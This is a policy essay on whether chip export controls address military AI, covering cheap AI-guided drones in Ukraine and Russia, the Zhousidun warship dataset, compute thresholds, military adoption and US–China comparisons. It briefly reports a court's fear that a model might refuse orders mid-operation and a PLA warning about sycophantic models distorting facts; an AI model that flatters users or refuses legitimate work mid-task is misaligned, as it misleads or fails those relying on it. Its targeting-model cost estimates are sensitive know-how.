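Gupta and Reddie base their argument on weapons of this kind. They use "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. They argue that modern wars of attrition favour the side that destroys expensive equipment with cheap equipment, and that AI helps by making a cheap drone more likely to hit. An adversary therefore needs only a model good enough to threaten costly things such as aircraft carriers and advanced fighters, and doesn't have to match American spending on data centres. On this view, the AI uses that matter most include target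 recognition, damage assessment and sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors into one picture). A limit on large clusters restricts none of these, and may also lead officials to believe they have dealt with the danger.

They do not claim that compute is irrelevant. Their evidence for small, specialised weapons is one case from Ukraine and a much weaker one from China.

### Small models in Ukraine

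Gupta and Reddie write that Ukraine is deploying models with millions of parameters "at scale" on Jetson Orins, small Nvidia computers for robots and cameras. They cite Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips inside drones. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a camera and computer board for $50 to $100. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch. The software then tracks the target and flies the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

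Bondar reports that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses almost seven drones per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it, which roughly fits her statement that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. But she also says that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, while the midpoints imply five times. The figures rest largely on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in high hit rates. Even a threefold gain would be very large for a $100 part.

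Some of Gupta and Reddie's details are less secure:

- The report's key findings call the models small but give no number of parameters.
- The Jetson Orin appears in the report's account of the Vector, a reconnaissance drone from a company based partly in Germany, and not in its accounts of the cheap Ukrainian attack drones.
- Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all, so "at scale" then meant about 0.5 percent. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense, but that was an ambition, not a result.
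- Gupta and Reddie say that the models are about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models. Developers publish language models with only a few hundred million parameters, so for a vision model with tens of millions the ratio is closer to ten.

None of this shows that a drone needs a large cluster. If anything, a drone that runs on a $50 board is stronger evidence against that idea than one that runs on a Jetson.

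### The Zhousidun dataset

In August 2023, researchers at Berkeley found a dataset of 608 labelled pictures on a public website for sharing training data. The pictures show American and allied warships, mostly destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. The dataset is called Zhousidun, the Chinese term for Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Gupta and Reddie say its creators meant it for training a model to "identify and target" these parts.

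The original study, *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024), is much more cautious. It traced the account that posted the dataset to ShanghaiTech University but could not determine whether the dataset's creator was a naval scientist, an academic or a student hoping to impress an employer. Gupta and Reddie both worked on that study, yet their later paper states a purpose for the dataset that the study had left open.

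The study also tested the dataset's usefulness by training YOLOv8, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures, on 557 of the images. The researchers kept the other 51 for testing, then tried the model on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea. Precision is the share of the model's detections that were right, and recall is the share of the real components that it found. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when precision and recall are higher.

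| Test | Overall score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures held back from the dataset | 0.93 | – | – |
| Computer-generated views, all angles | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Computer-generated views, from above | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The model missed about three in four components from a new set of angles, and more than four in five from above, the angle a satellite would have. Gupta and colleagues conclude that militaries would be unlikely to field it. They suggest that adding a small number of real images could turn it into a powerful detector, but they did not test this. The artificial scenes may also have been harder for the model than photographs of real ships.

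As evidence of a Chinese weapon, then, the dataset is weak. It is much better evidence of how little computing such work takes. The researchers used ten P100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2016. This version of YOLOv8 has about 44 million parameters and needs roughly 1.65 × 10^11 operations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many per image, and the model went through the 557 images 200 times:

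3 × (1.65 × 10^11) × 557 × 200 ≈ 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 60 million times as much computing. One H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could complete the smaller calculation in under three minutes. Developers often start from a model already trained on everyday photographs. That earlier training takes far more computing, but anyone can download such a model.

### Russia's AI-guided drones

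Russia is a harder test of the claim that chips determine military AI capability, because it has so few. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, April 2026) reports that Russia's national AI strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop (10^18 operations a second) by 2030. The starting figure equals the capacity of about 74 H100 chips if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 1,100 if it refers to the 64-bit operations used in supercomputer rankings. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) also describes Russia as behind in both supercomputing and large language models.

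Russia nevertheless uses AI guidance in large numbers of weapons. The Molniya is a foam and plywood aircraft that reportedly cost about $300 in its first version. Once the operator picks a target, the software tracks it as a moving object that stands out from its background. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. According to CSIS, every version now in mass production has basic AI functions. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated weapon that costs around $50,000.

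The V2U carries a Jetson Orin and reportedly runs YOLOv5, an older model from the same family as the one in the Zhousidun study. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no radio link, so no operator could have steered them or approved a target. The drones fly in groups of six or seven and may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though CSIS calls this an inference.

In July 2026 a self-targeting Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the New York Times investigation. People sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the point to hit, but the drone flew into an apartment building on the way. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports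 that a pilot usually had to confirm the target in earlier AI-guided drones.

How much autonomy this amounts to depends partly on the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says nobody has fielded a system that does everything on board, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest. Finding a Jetson in a weapon's wreckage doesn't prove that the weapon was autonomous. According to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, when Ukrainian military intelligence found one in Russia's S-71 cruise missile, it said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI.

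Export controls have done little to keep Nvidia's small Jetson computers out of Russian weapons. The cheapest Jetson Orin costs $249. The faster Orin NX performs up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second by the most generous count, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. That gives a TPP of 157 × 8 = 1,256, below both the 4,800 at which BIS controls any chip and the lower threshold of 1,600. The United States separately restricts exports to Russia for military use, and Nvidia says it doesn't sell Jetsons there and can't track resales. Ukrainian investigators have still linked Jetsons to four families of Russian weapons.

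Russia does rely on models trained on other countries' large clusters. CSIS reports that Russian developers build government and military applications on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Russia's drones show that a state can field AI weapons without training a frontier model, but such a state may still find one useful.

### What each task needs

In a 2024 submission, CNAS authors writing in a personal capacity sorted AI systems by the hardware they need. They said that general models need thousands of controlled chips, but listed four specialised uses that needed only tens to hundreds: code generation, protein prediction, image classification and robotic navigation. They added that developers could often train these specialised models fairly cheaply on ordinary gaming chips.

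Code generation now belongs at the high-compute end of CNAS's list, because the best models for programming and hacking are general frontier models. The most demanding models also need more computing power than before. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three months would take about 3,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, and training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 160,000. If ten chips from 2016 are enough for image recognition, it needs even less computing power than CNAS suggested.

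The table applies these figures to military tasks. The entries for sensor fusion and drone groups are rough estimates, because public sources describe the finished systems but not how developers trained them.

| Task | Chips to train the model | Hardware to run it | Effect of a limit on large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard target recognition | Ten old ones | A module for $50 to a few hundred dollars | None |
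| Sensor fusion | Tens to hundreds | A small computer at each sensor, plus servers | Very little |
| Drone groups | Tens to hundreds | One module per drone | Very little |
| Planning | None for routes and fuel, thousands for a language model | One server | Delays better language models |
| Cyber operations | Thousands to over 100,000 for the strongest models | One server or more | Delays the strongest tools |
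| General-purpose agents | Thousands to over 100,000 | Hundreds of chips for thousands of agents | Delays better agents |

A limit on large training clusters can affect work that depends on reading, writing and programming across many subjects. It has little effect on recognising objects, steering towards them or keeping a few drones together. A drone's computer has to be small, light and cheap enough to lose in an attack, so it can't run a very large model, whatever the export rules allow.

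Gupta and Reddie say that an adversary can use less restricted hardware for targeting, autonomy and cyber operations. Their argument is strong for drones and probably right for simple cyberattacks. It is weak for advanced hacking, because the newest models solve attack simulations that slightly older models fail every time, and no small specialised model is known to solve them.

### What large models could add to small ones

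Supporters of compute controls can accept the table and still argue that large models matter on the battlefield indirectly, for example because they help to build small ones by labelling pictures, writing code or producing training examples. Labelling is a bottleneck. According to CSIS, Ukraine's defence ministry lacked the staff to label its drone footage and relied on volunteers and private companies. A general model that can interpret images could plausibly do much of this labelling.

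However, neither of CSIS's studies documents a case in which a large model labelled the data for a fielded drone. Labelling also wouldn't need many chips. If one image takes about 1,000 tokens, a million images would take about a billion, which sixteen H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could process in little more than a day. A developer could use a downloaded model, and a later restriction wouldn't remove labels it had already produced. On present evidence, labelling is a reason to want a good general model, but not necessarily the newest one.

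Another argument is that a force running thousands of agents or analysing thousands of video feeds needs a lot of inference. Direct evidence comes from Ukraine, where Delta, the military's shared digital map, receives tens of terabytes of data a day. Automated analysis uses so much computing power that the team behind Delta reserves after-the-fact analysis for the footage people find hardest to interpret, such as blurred or high-altitude video, though it could cover more with more chips.

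The amounts of computing are modest, though. At 30 frames a second, a model like the one in the Zhousidun study needs about 5 × 10^12 operations a second for each feed. Even at 10 percent of peak speed, 50 H200s could handle 1,000 feeds. The chips wouldn't have to be in one building, because each feed is a separate job. This kind of demand is a good reason to restrict a rival's total number of chips rather than concentrate on large clusters. Language-model agents would need far more computing, but no military is publicly known to run them in very large numbers.

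The most interesting argument is that small models fail in situations nobody prepared them for, while a general model may cope. The evidence for the failures is good:

- The Zhousidun model's score halved when the viewpoint changed.
- Ukraine trained its first vehicle-recognition models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, and they became much less useful once the fighting moved away from the roads.
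- Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new type.
- In Zaporizhzhia, defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

There is much less evidence that large general models would do better. Gupta and colleagues note that vision transformers, a newer design that improves well as it gets larger, beat programs like YOLO by at least 17 percent on standard tests. Transformers are harder to train and less suited to a small drone's computer, but a ground station could use them. However, the Ukrainian team found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. The team compared them with a larger vision model of the time, not a frontier model of 2026.

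Small models are also quick to retrain. If an army can collect new pictures, label them and update its drones within a week, it may not matter much that each version is brittle. A general model would be most useful during that week, or when the other side changes its disguises faster than anyone can collect examples. A fair test would show a small detector and a large model the same newly disguised vehicles, then measure how long it took to retrain the small one to match the large one.

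### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

This dispute also affects regulation, because several laws use a training-compute threshold to decide which models need scrutiny. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that any fixed threshold could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024) describe her argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* and disagree with it.

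Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, though they accept that it is a crude measure of what a model can do and an even cruder measure of its danger. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, an outsider such as the company that rents out the chips can check it, and reducing it to avoid the rules usually makes the model worse. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative but come later, so high compute should lead to notification and testing, and the precautions should depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's critique overlooks this limited role.

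The case for using a training-compute threshold to decide which general-purpose models to examine is persuasive, but the threshold is less precise than it looks. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match an unimproved one at the 10^26 threshold. They would still count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning then usually used about 1 percent as much. That reason has weakened since developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

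No threshold on training compute could practically catch the weapons that worry Gupta and Reddie. The Zhousidun model used almost two billion times less than 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold low enough to include it would also cover a great many student projects. Heim and Koessler agree that some small models could be dangerous and would rely partly on other laws to regulate them.

Their defence doesn't carry over easily to export controls. A domestic regulator can use compute to choose which models to test, then lift the precautions if the tests go well. BIS can't do this with the PLA, which won't submit its models for testing. But a chip control aims to hold back all of a rival's models, so it can succeed even if compute is a poor guide to how dangerous any one of them is. Gupta and Reddie treat model thresholds and chip controls as parts of the same mistake, but their objection to compute as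 a measure applies much more directly to the thresholds. Against chip controls, they have to argue that the controls miss the weapons that matter, and whether that is true depends on the task.

### Could governments test for weapons instead?

Gupta and Reddie would define an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The definition also covers systems that materially help with such things, and it applies regardless of the amount of compute. They model it on the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons largely by their effects and use.

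They would then measure capability with "live" benchmarks, which evaluators keep running and updating. In a cyber test, a model would have to produce a working exploit, and in a military one it might have to recognise targets with a damaged sensor or under jamming. Each test would specify the hardware, so that officials could see what hardware a task requires. CAISI would design the tests, and they would run on a secure part of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power. Chip makers would have to provide new hardware for testing before getting export licences, and the Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds based on the results.

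The definition does not work well on the paper's own examples. It counts a system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws as a weapon, whatever its developer intended. The leading general-purpose models can now do this, so the definition would cover many of the models that compute thresholds already cover. It also exempts a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets, but includes systems that become dangerous after "low-resource modifications". The Zhousidun study turned an ordinary object detector into a crude radar detector using 557 pictures, and it is unclear whether that counts as substantial retraining or a low-resource modification.

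Testing is feasible, as the quick British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed. American companies that want licences would have a reason to cooperate, and anyone can test an open-weight model. But testers would not have access to a rival's private or military models. Ukraine could read the code in Russia's drones only because it recovered the modules and Russia had not encrypted them.

Enforcement is the larger problem. If a benchmark showed that a $249 module could guide an attack drone, Gupta and Reddie's scheme would require the Commerce Department to update its thresholds. The department would then be trying to control small computers that students and start-ups buy, and that sanctions have already failed to keep out of Russian weapons. If it left the module uncontrolled, the danger would be known but not reduced. Restrictions based on the buyer's intent are no easier to enforce,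 because BIS already bans many sales for military use and resellers hide the buyer.

Testing also carries risks. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the benchmarks and that a central evaluator could become a bottleneck. They want outside researchers to develop the best possible algorithms for the tests. For a task such as designing toxic molecules, that research could create the ability it was meant to measure.

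The lack of a definition has also been blamed for American chip policy's drift from security towards industrial bargaining. A clear test would force officials to say which military task a control is meant to hinder, which they seldom do now. It probably wouldn't stop a president who wanted a trade deal, since the government could change a benchmark as easily as a threshold.

The proposal looks more practical for improving chip controls than for replacing them. CAISI could run the same military tasks with small, medium and large models, on a Jetson, a gaming card and a rack of H200s, and record where performance stopped improving. If target recognition levelled off on the Jetson while hacking kept improving with the largest models, BIS would have a much better basis for deciding which chips are worth restricting.

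## What besides computing power decides whether armed forces gain?

Tests can show which chips and models a military task needs, but not how well an armed force will use them. The force has to get the model to the right people, connect it to their data and often change how they work. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, counts this as one of five separate races between the United States and China. Scholars have studied the same problem in older technologies, and they disagree about who is likely to gain from AI.

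### Cost and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain which armed forces gain from a military innovation. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies it to AI. In this theory, an armed force needs money to buy an innovation and may also have to reorganise to use it, for example by changing what it sees as its main task or lowering the status of its leading officers. If an innovation is cheap and fits existing habits, it spreads quickly and being first brings little advantage. If it is expensive, rich countries keep the advantage for longer. If it requires a lot of reorganisation, even a rich leading power may fail to adopt it and fall behind.

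Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own, and this transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy their approach but failed.

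The organisational side of this case applies well to language models. A headquarters that uses a model only to write its usual reports faster is making the Royal Navy's mistake. The larger gain may come from a different kind of headquarters, such as the US Army's 20-person targeting cell, but such a change threatens many officers' jobs. Horowitz thought Maven would be fairly easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage threatens no high-status job. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself.

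The argument about cost applies less well to language models. Every aircraft carrier is expensive, but most of a language model's cost is in training, which a force avoids by downloading the weights. Horowitz expected high computing costs to prolong the leaders' advantage, but noted that a trained algorithm is software and spreads more easily.

The theory's weak point is that it is hard to measure how well an organisation can change before it has tried. In an exchange on H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, critics objected that Horowitz had judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, when size would have been a better guide. Neither age nor size would help much in comparing the American and Chinese armed forces, since both are old and large.

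### Spread through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when a technology has uses almost everywhere, spreading it through the economy matters more than inventing it first. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) extends the argument to armed forces. General-purpose technologies such as electricity keep improving, but they bring their full benefits only after people have changed much else around them. Their military effects are therefore broad and slow, and some are indirect, such as more productive arms factories. The forces that gain most are those that can draw on a large civilian base of engineers, companies and equipment.

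The main case is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia's military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidised industry and built relatively advanced electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own, imported critical parts, and did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew their marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

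Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills, to check whether Russia was simply bad at new technology. Russia came closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and some designs as good as any abroad.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case, and the outcome at Tannenberg had other causes too. The dependence on civilian industry carries over very well to language models, which both the Pentagon and the PLA get from companies. The slow timetable is more doubtful. Ding and Dafoe estimated that AI's main military effects could take until around the 2050s if it followed electricity's path, but Claude was supporting a war fifteen months after Palantir announced that it would bring the model to classified networks. Electricity needed generators, wires and new machines at every site, while a language model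 can reach many users over networks they already have.

Still, quick success in one targeting system does not amount to wide adoption. The US Navy could have begun to use radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Horowitz's work and that of Ding and Dafoe suggest different effects from chip controls. In one of Horowitz's scenarios, commercial AI spreads quickly to armed forces around the world, so any lead gained from chips soon shrinks. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a country-wide restriction could weaken the PLA by slowing the use of AI in Chinese factories and software companies, an effect that would not show up in the PLA's own purchases. This would happen only if those companies lacked the chips to run models, since they can download the models.

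Analysts also disagree about which country spreads technology better. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding explains why he thinks China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) presents two analysts' view that China concentrates on widespread, practical uses while Washington and Silicon Valley are preoccupied with superintelligence. Wide adoption also takes chips, so critics who say that adoption matters more than compute are separating two things that are partly linked. An article in Foreign Affairs notes that Chinese companies can't easily match their American competitors' ability to bear the computing cost of serving customers.

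### From a model to a working system

A lack of suitable data is often the first obstacle. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz points out that a chatbot trained on the internet won't help anyone detect a Russian missile launch faster, because that takes specialised data. Few people outside armed forces and intelligence agencies have recordings of how an enemy radar behaves. The shortage matters less for staff work, since an officer can give a general model the relevant documents without retraining it.

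Those documents are often secret, so the force has to run the model on closed networks, with its own servers and security approvals. To help with a strike, the software also needs current information from sensors and a way to pass orders to weapons. Much of this equipment is old and was not designed to work together.

Testing also takes time, and new models keep arriving. If the best American models are six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Pentagon takes eight months longer than the PLA to approve a new model, American soldiers have no lead.

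Staffing is another constraint. Armed forces compete for engineers with companies that pay much more. The US Army had the same problem before the First World War, when an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month and a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Users can also trust a model too much or too little. In the Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz defines automation bias as trusting an algorithm more than its known accuracy justifies. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 objects and gets 80 percent right. An officer who believes it is 95 percent accurate expects 50 errors when there are 200, and may stop checking too early. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, leaves a useful tool unused.

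Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little tend to trust it too much, and people who know more judge it better. A short introductory course could therefore make an army's use of AI worse. Better models don't remove the problem, because people have less reason to question a tool that is right nine times out of ten. According to officials' leaked accounts of the Minab inquiry, some American staff had relied too heavily on Maven.

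### What Chinese experts worry about

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discuss obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

Their most specific complaints are about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war for over four decades, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Other authors described old communication links that can't send sensor data to processing centres in real time, and equipment that different groups develop without common standards. Testing is expensive, and nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.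 Many authors also distrusted AI that is hard to explain, predict or control, partly because it might hit friendly troops or start a war by mistake.

These articles are good evidence of what the experts worried about but weaker evidence of the PLA's actual condition. Many of the authors had no access to secret programmes. Open criticism of the PLA is risky, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This method may overstate some problems, while censorship may hide others. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence about language models in particular.

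Another CSET study of Chinese articles names three main obstacles: limited access to data, too few people with security clearances and technical knowledge, and a shortage of high-end chips. Chip controls directly affect only the last of these.

More recent evidence suggests that some of the obstacles are easing:

- **Networks.** According to ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the House report of November says that the PLA has explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks, for software development and AI agents.
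- **Data.** Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. Such distillation helps with text and code, but it can't supply the signature of a radar that nobody in China has recorded.
- **Testing.** Chinese state television reported that the air force had used a strike-planning system in a large exercise to select targets and coordinate more than 100 tactical units, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. State television has every reason to make such a system look good.

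Progress on staff and trust is much less evident. Segye Ilbo also describes a July 2026 paper by researchers from the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They wrote that the Chinese military uses its models mostly to answer questions and generate content, and that the models perform considerably worse than foreign ones. They also found that the military has too few specialists, and said that experts hired from industry know too little about military work. The researchers were calling for more investment, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

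An engineer at the institute that designs China's stealth fighters warned that text from language models can contradict basic laws of physics, according to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June the PLA's newspaper called models that distort facts to suit their users a "severe threat".

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, examined the same newspaper. The number of articles affirming that the commander has the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN. The newspaper probably also wrote more about AI in general, so the rise doesn't prove that distrust has grown.

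### How the two countries compare

In the Foreign Affairs article *China’s AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) think the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. They worry more about speed. American defence purchasing has long been very slow, although Congress and the White House have begun to reform it. The PLA runs many cheap, short projects with whatever technology is available, and Beijing subsidises civilian companies that adapt their products for military use.

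Quick experiments help an armed force learn, but a prototype still has to work in the field. Bresnick and colleagues use Ukraine to show that training drone operators quickly and keeping them from shooting down their own side's drones matter as much as the drones. American forces have used Maven in war, while the PLA has had no comparable test and lacks much of the data that combat provides.

The two countries also have different reasons to want decision software. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained people. Bresnick and colleagues write that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI in place of weak, inexperienced officers. That could be dangerous in a crisis, since such officers are the least able to notice a bad recommendation. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making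 may keep it from gaining much from this software.

The United States has damaged its own position in a dispute with a supplier. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, a California judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government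 opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials, including Jake Sullivan, want the court to reconsider its ruling and warn that it could limit the government's access to advanced AI. They noted that the Pentagon still wanted Claude Mythos for its cyber abilities.

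A commander can't base plans on software that may refuse an order, but banning a leading model gives up some of the advantage that chip controls are meant to protect. The loss may be small, because several American companies are ahead of their Chinese rivals and three of them have agreed to supply classified networks. But switching models is slow. In March the Pentagon was still using Claude in the Iran campaign because it was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

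A Chinese company has much less freedom to refuse the PLA. Beijing has a more serious conflict with its own generals. After Xi Jinping's purges, only about a fifth of key military posts have permanent holders, according to an estimate in tportal's *Nešto se čudno događa u vrhu kineske vojske*, a Croatian summary of Lim's article. Lim argues that frightened officers may exaggerate how ready their units are. Software that relies on their reports would repeat the exaggeration and make it look objective.

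### A worked example: wide adoption or a better model?

In a hypothetical case, two armed forces each have 100 intelligence units. One uses a weaker model in 60 of its units, and each of these produces 10 more useful reports a day than it would without a model. The other uses a stronger model in only 20 units. The table shows how the comparison changes as the stronger model improves.

| Extra reports per unit with the stronger model | Total, stronger model in 20 units | Total, weaker model in 60 units | Which force gains more? |
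|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240 | 600 | The one with the weaker model |
| 20 | 400 | 600 | The one with the weaker model |
| 30 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 50 | 1,000 | 600 | The one with the stronger model |

The weaker model is in three times as many units, so the stronger one has to add more than three times as much per unit to produce a larger total gain. A lead of six to eight months is unlikely to achieve that for summaries and translation, where improvements eventually become hard to notice. The force with the stronger model would gain more by putting it in more units. If each unit gained 20 reports, doubling the number of units from 20 to 40 would raise the total from 400 to 800, more than the other force's gain.

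Wide adoption doesn't help if the weaker model can't do the task at all, as with older models on the Zero Energy hacking test. A single unit with a model that works gains more than sixty units with one that always fails. A state also needs only a few hacking teams, so wide adoption matters less for hacking.

The example treats all units as equally important, but a sensible force would give the model first to the units that benefit most, so 20 units could account for much more than a fifth of the possible gain. Neither country publishes how many of its units use language models, so the example can't show which is ahead today.

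### Could AI agents remove the barriers?

This section has so far assumed that people do the work of adoption, but a capable AI agent could do some of it. It could digitise paper records, write code to connect two old systems, run thousands of tests or answer a new user's questions. It could also stand in for some of the specialists that an armed force can't hire.

If agents work this way, a better model also spreads faster. In the example, suppose agents let the force with the stronger model extend it from 20 units to 40. The model would then need to be only 1.5 times as useful per unit, instead of three times, for that force to match the other. Computing power would matter more than the critics think, both for training good agents and for running many of them.

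This is the best reply to the view that organisation matters more than chips, but there is little military evidence for it so far. The PLA is interested in trying agents on isolated networks, but no public source shows how much time they save. The advantage might also be brief, because digitising records and connecting databases may not need the newest model, so a force with a downloaded model could catch up on those jobs.

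Agents can't remove every barrier. They can't give an army records of battles it never fought, or make a frightened officer report honestly. People still have to decide which secret networks an agent may enter, and a cautious security office could take as long to approve an agent as any other software. A government can also ban the best agent available because of a dispute with the company that makes it.

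## Could a lead in computing power become a decisive military lead?

The agents that might help an army adopt AI can also help build better AI. Developers already have models write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and each new model can do more of this work. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. In its full form, which no developer has achieved, a model would build its successor without human involvement.

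Some supporters of chip controls think this process could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, so large that a rival could neither resist nor catch up in time. Their argument is about future models, which makes it much harder to test. It also means that someone could think language models added little to the war with Iran and still want to keep chips from China.

### How the lead would grow

The argument has five steps, each with its own assumption.

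| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Models take over much of AI research | They can do the hard parts, such as choosing experiments, as well as writing code |
| Research speeds up | Good ideas don't get harder to find faster than the models improve |
| The country with more chips speeds up more | AI research needs many chips, and the rival can't copy the results |
| The leader gains abilities that the rival lacks | Progress doesn't level off before it reaches them |
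| The leader uses them in time | Its forces can field them before the rival catches up or attacks |

The third step matters most for chip policy. If Chinese models are seven months behind and AI doubles the pace of American progress for a year, the gap at the end of that year depends on how fast Chinese models improve over the same period.

| Chinese pace during that year | Gap at the end, in months of today's progress | Time China then needs to reach the American level |
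|---|---|---|
| Also doubles | 7 | 3.5 months |
| Rises by half | 13 | 9 months |
| Stays the same | 19 | 19 months |

If AI doubles the speed of research on both sides, the follower makes the same progress in half the time, so the lag halves. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that a compute lead will grow, because the leader would also have to keep most of the speed-up to itself.

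### Anthropic's argument

In April 2025 Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* urged the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. It predicted AI that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone for days or weeks, and called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic thought such AI could arrive by 2027 and would give the first nation to have it "a decisive strategic advantage". In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, expected it within one to two years, slightly later than Anthropic had forecast, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

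The submission cites Epoch AI figures for the gap in computing power but no source for its claim of a decisive advantage. The figures show that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese ones threefold, which would widen the gap by two thirds every year.

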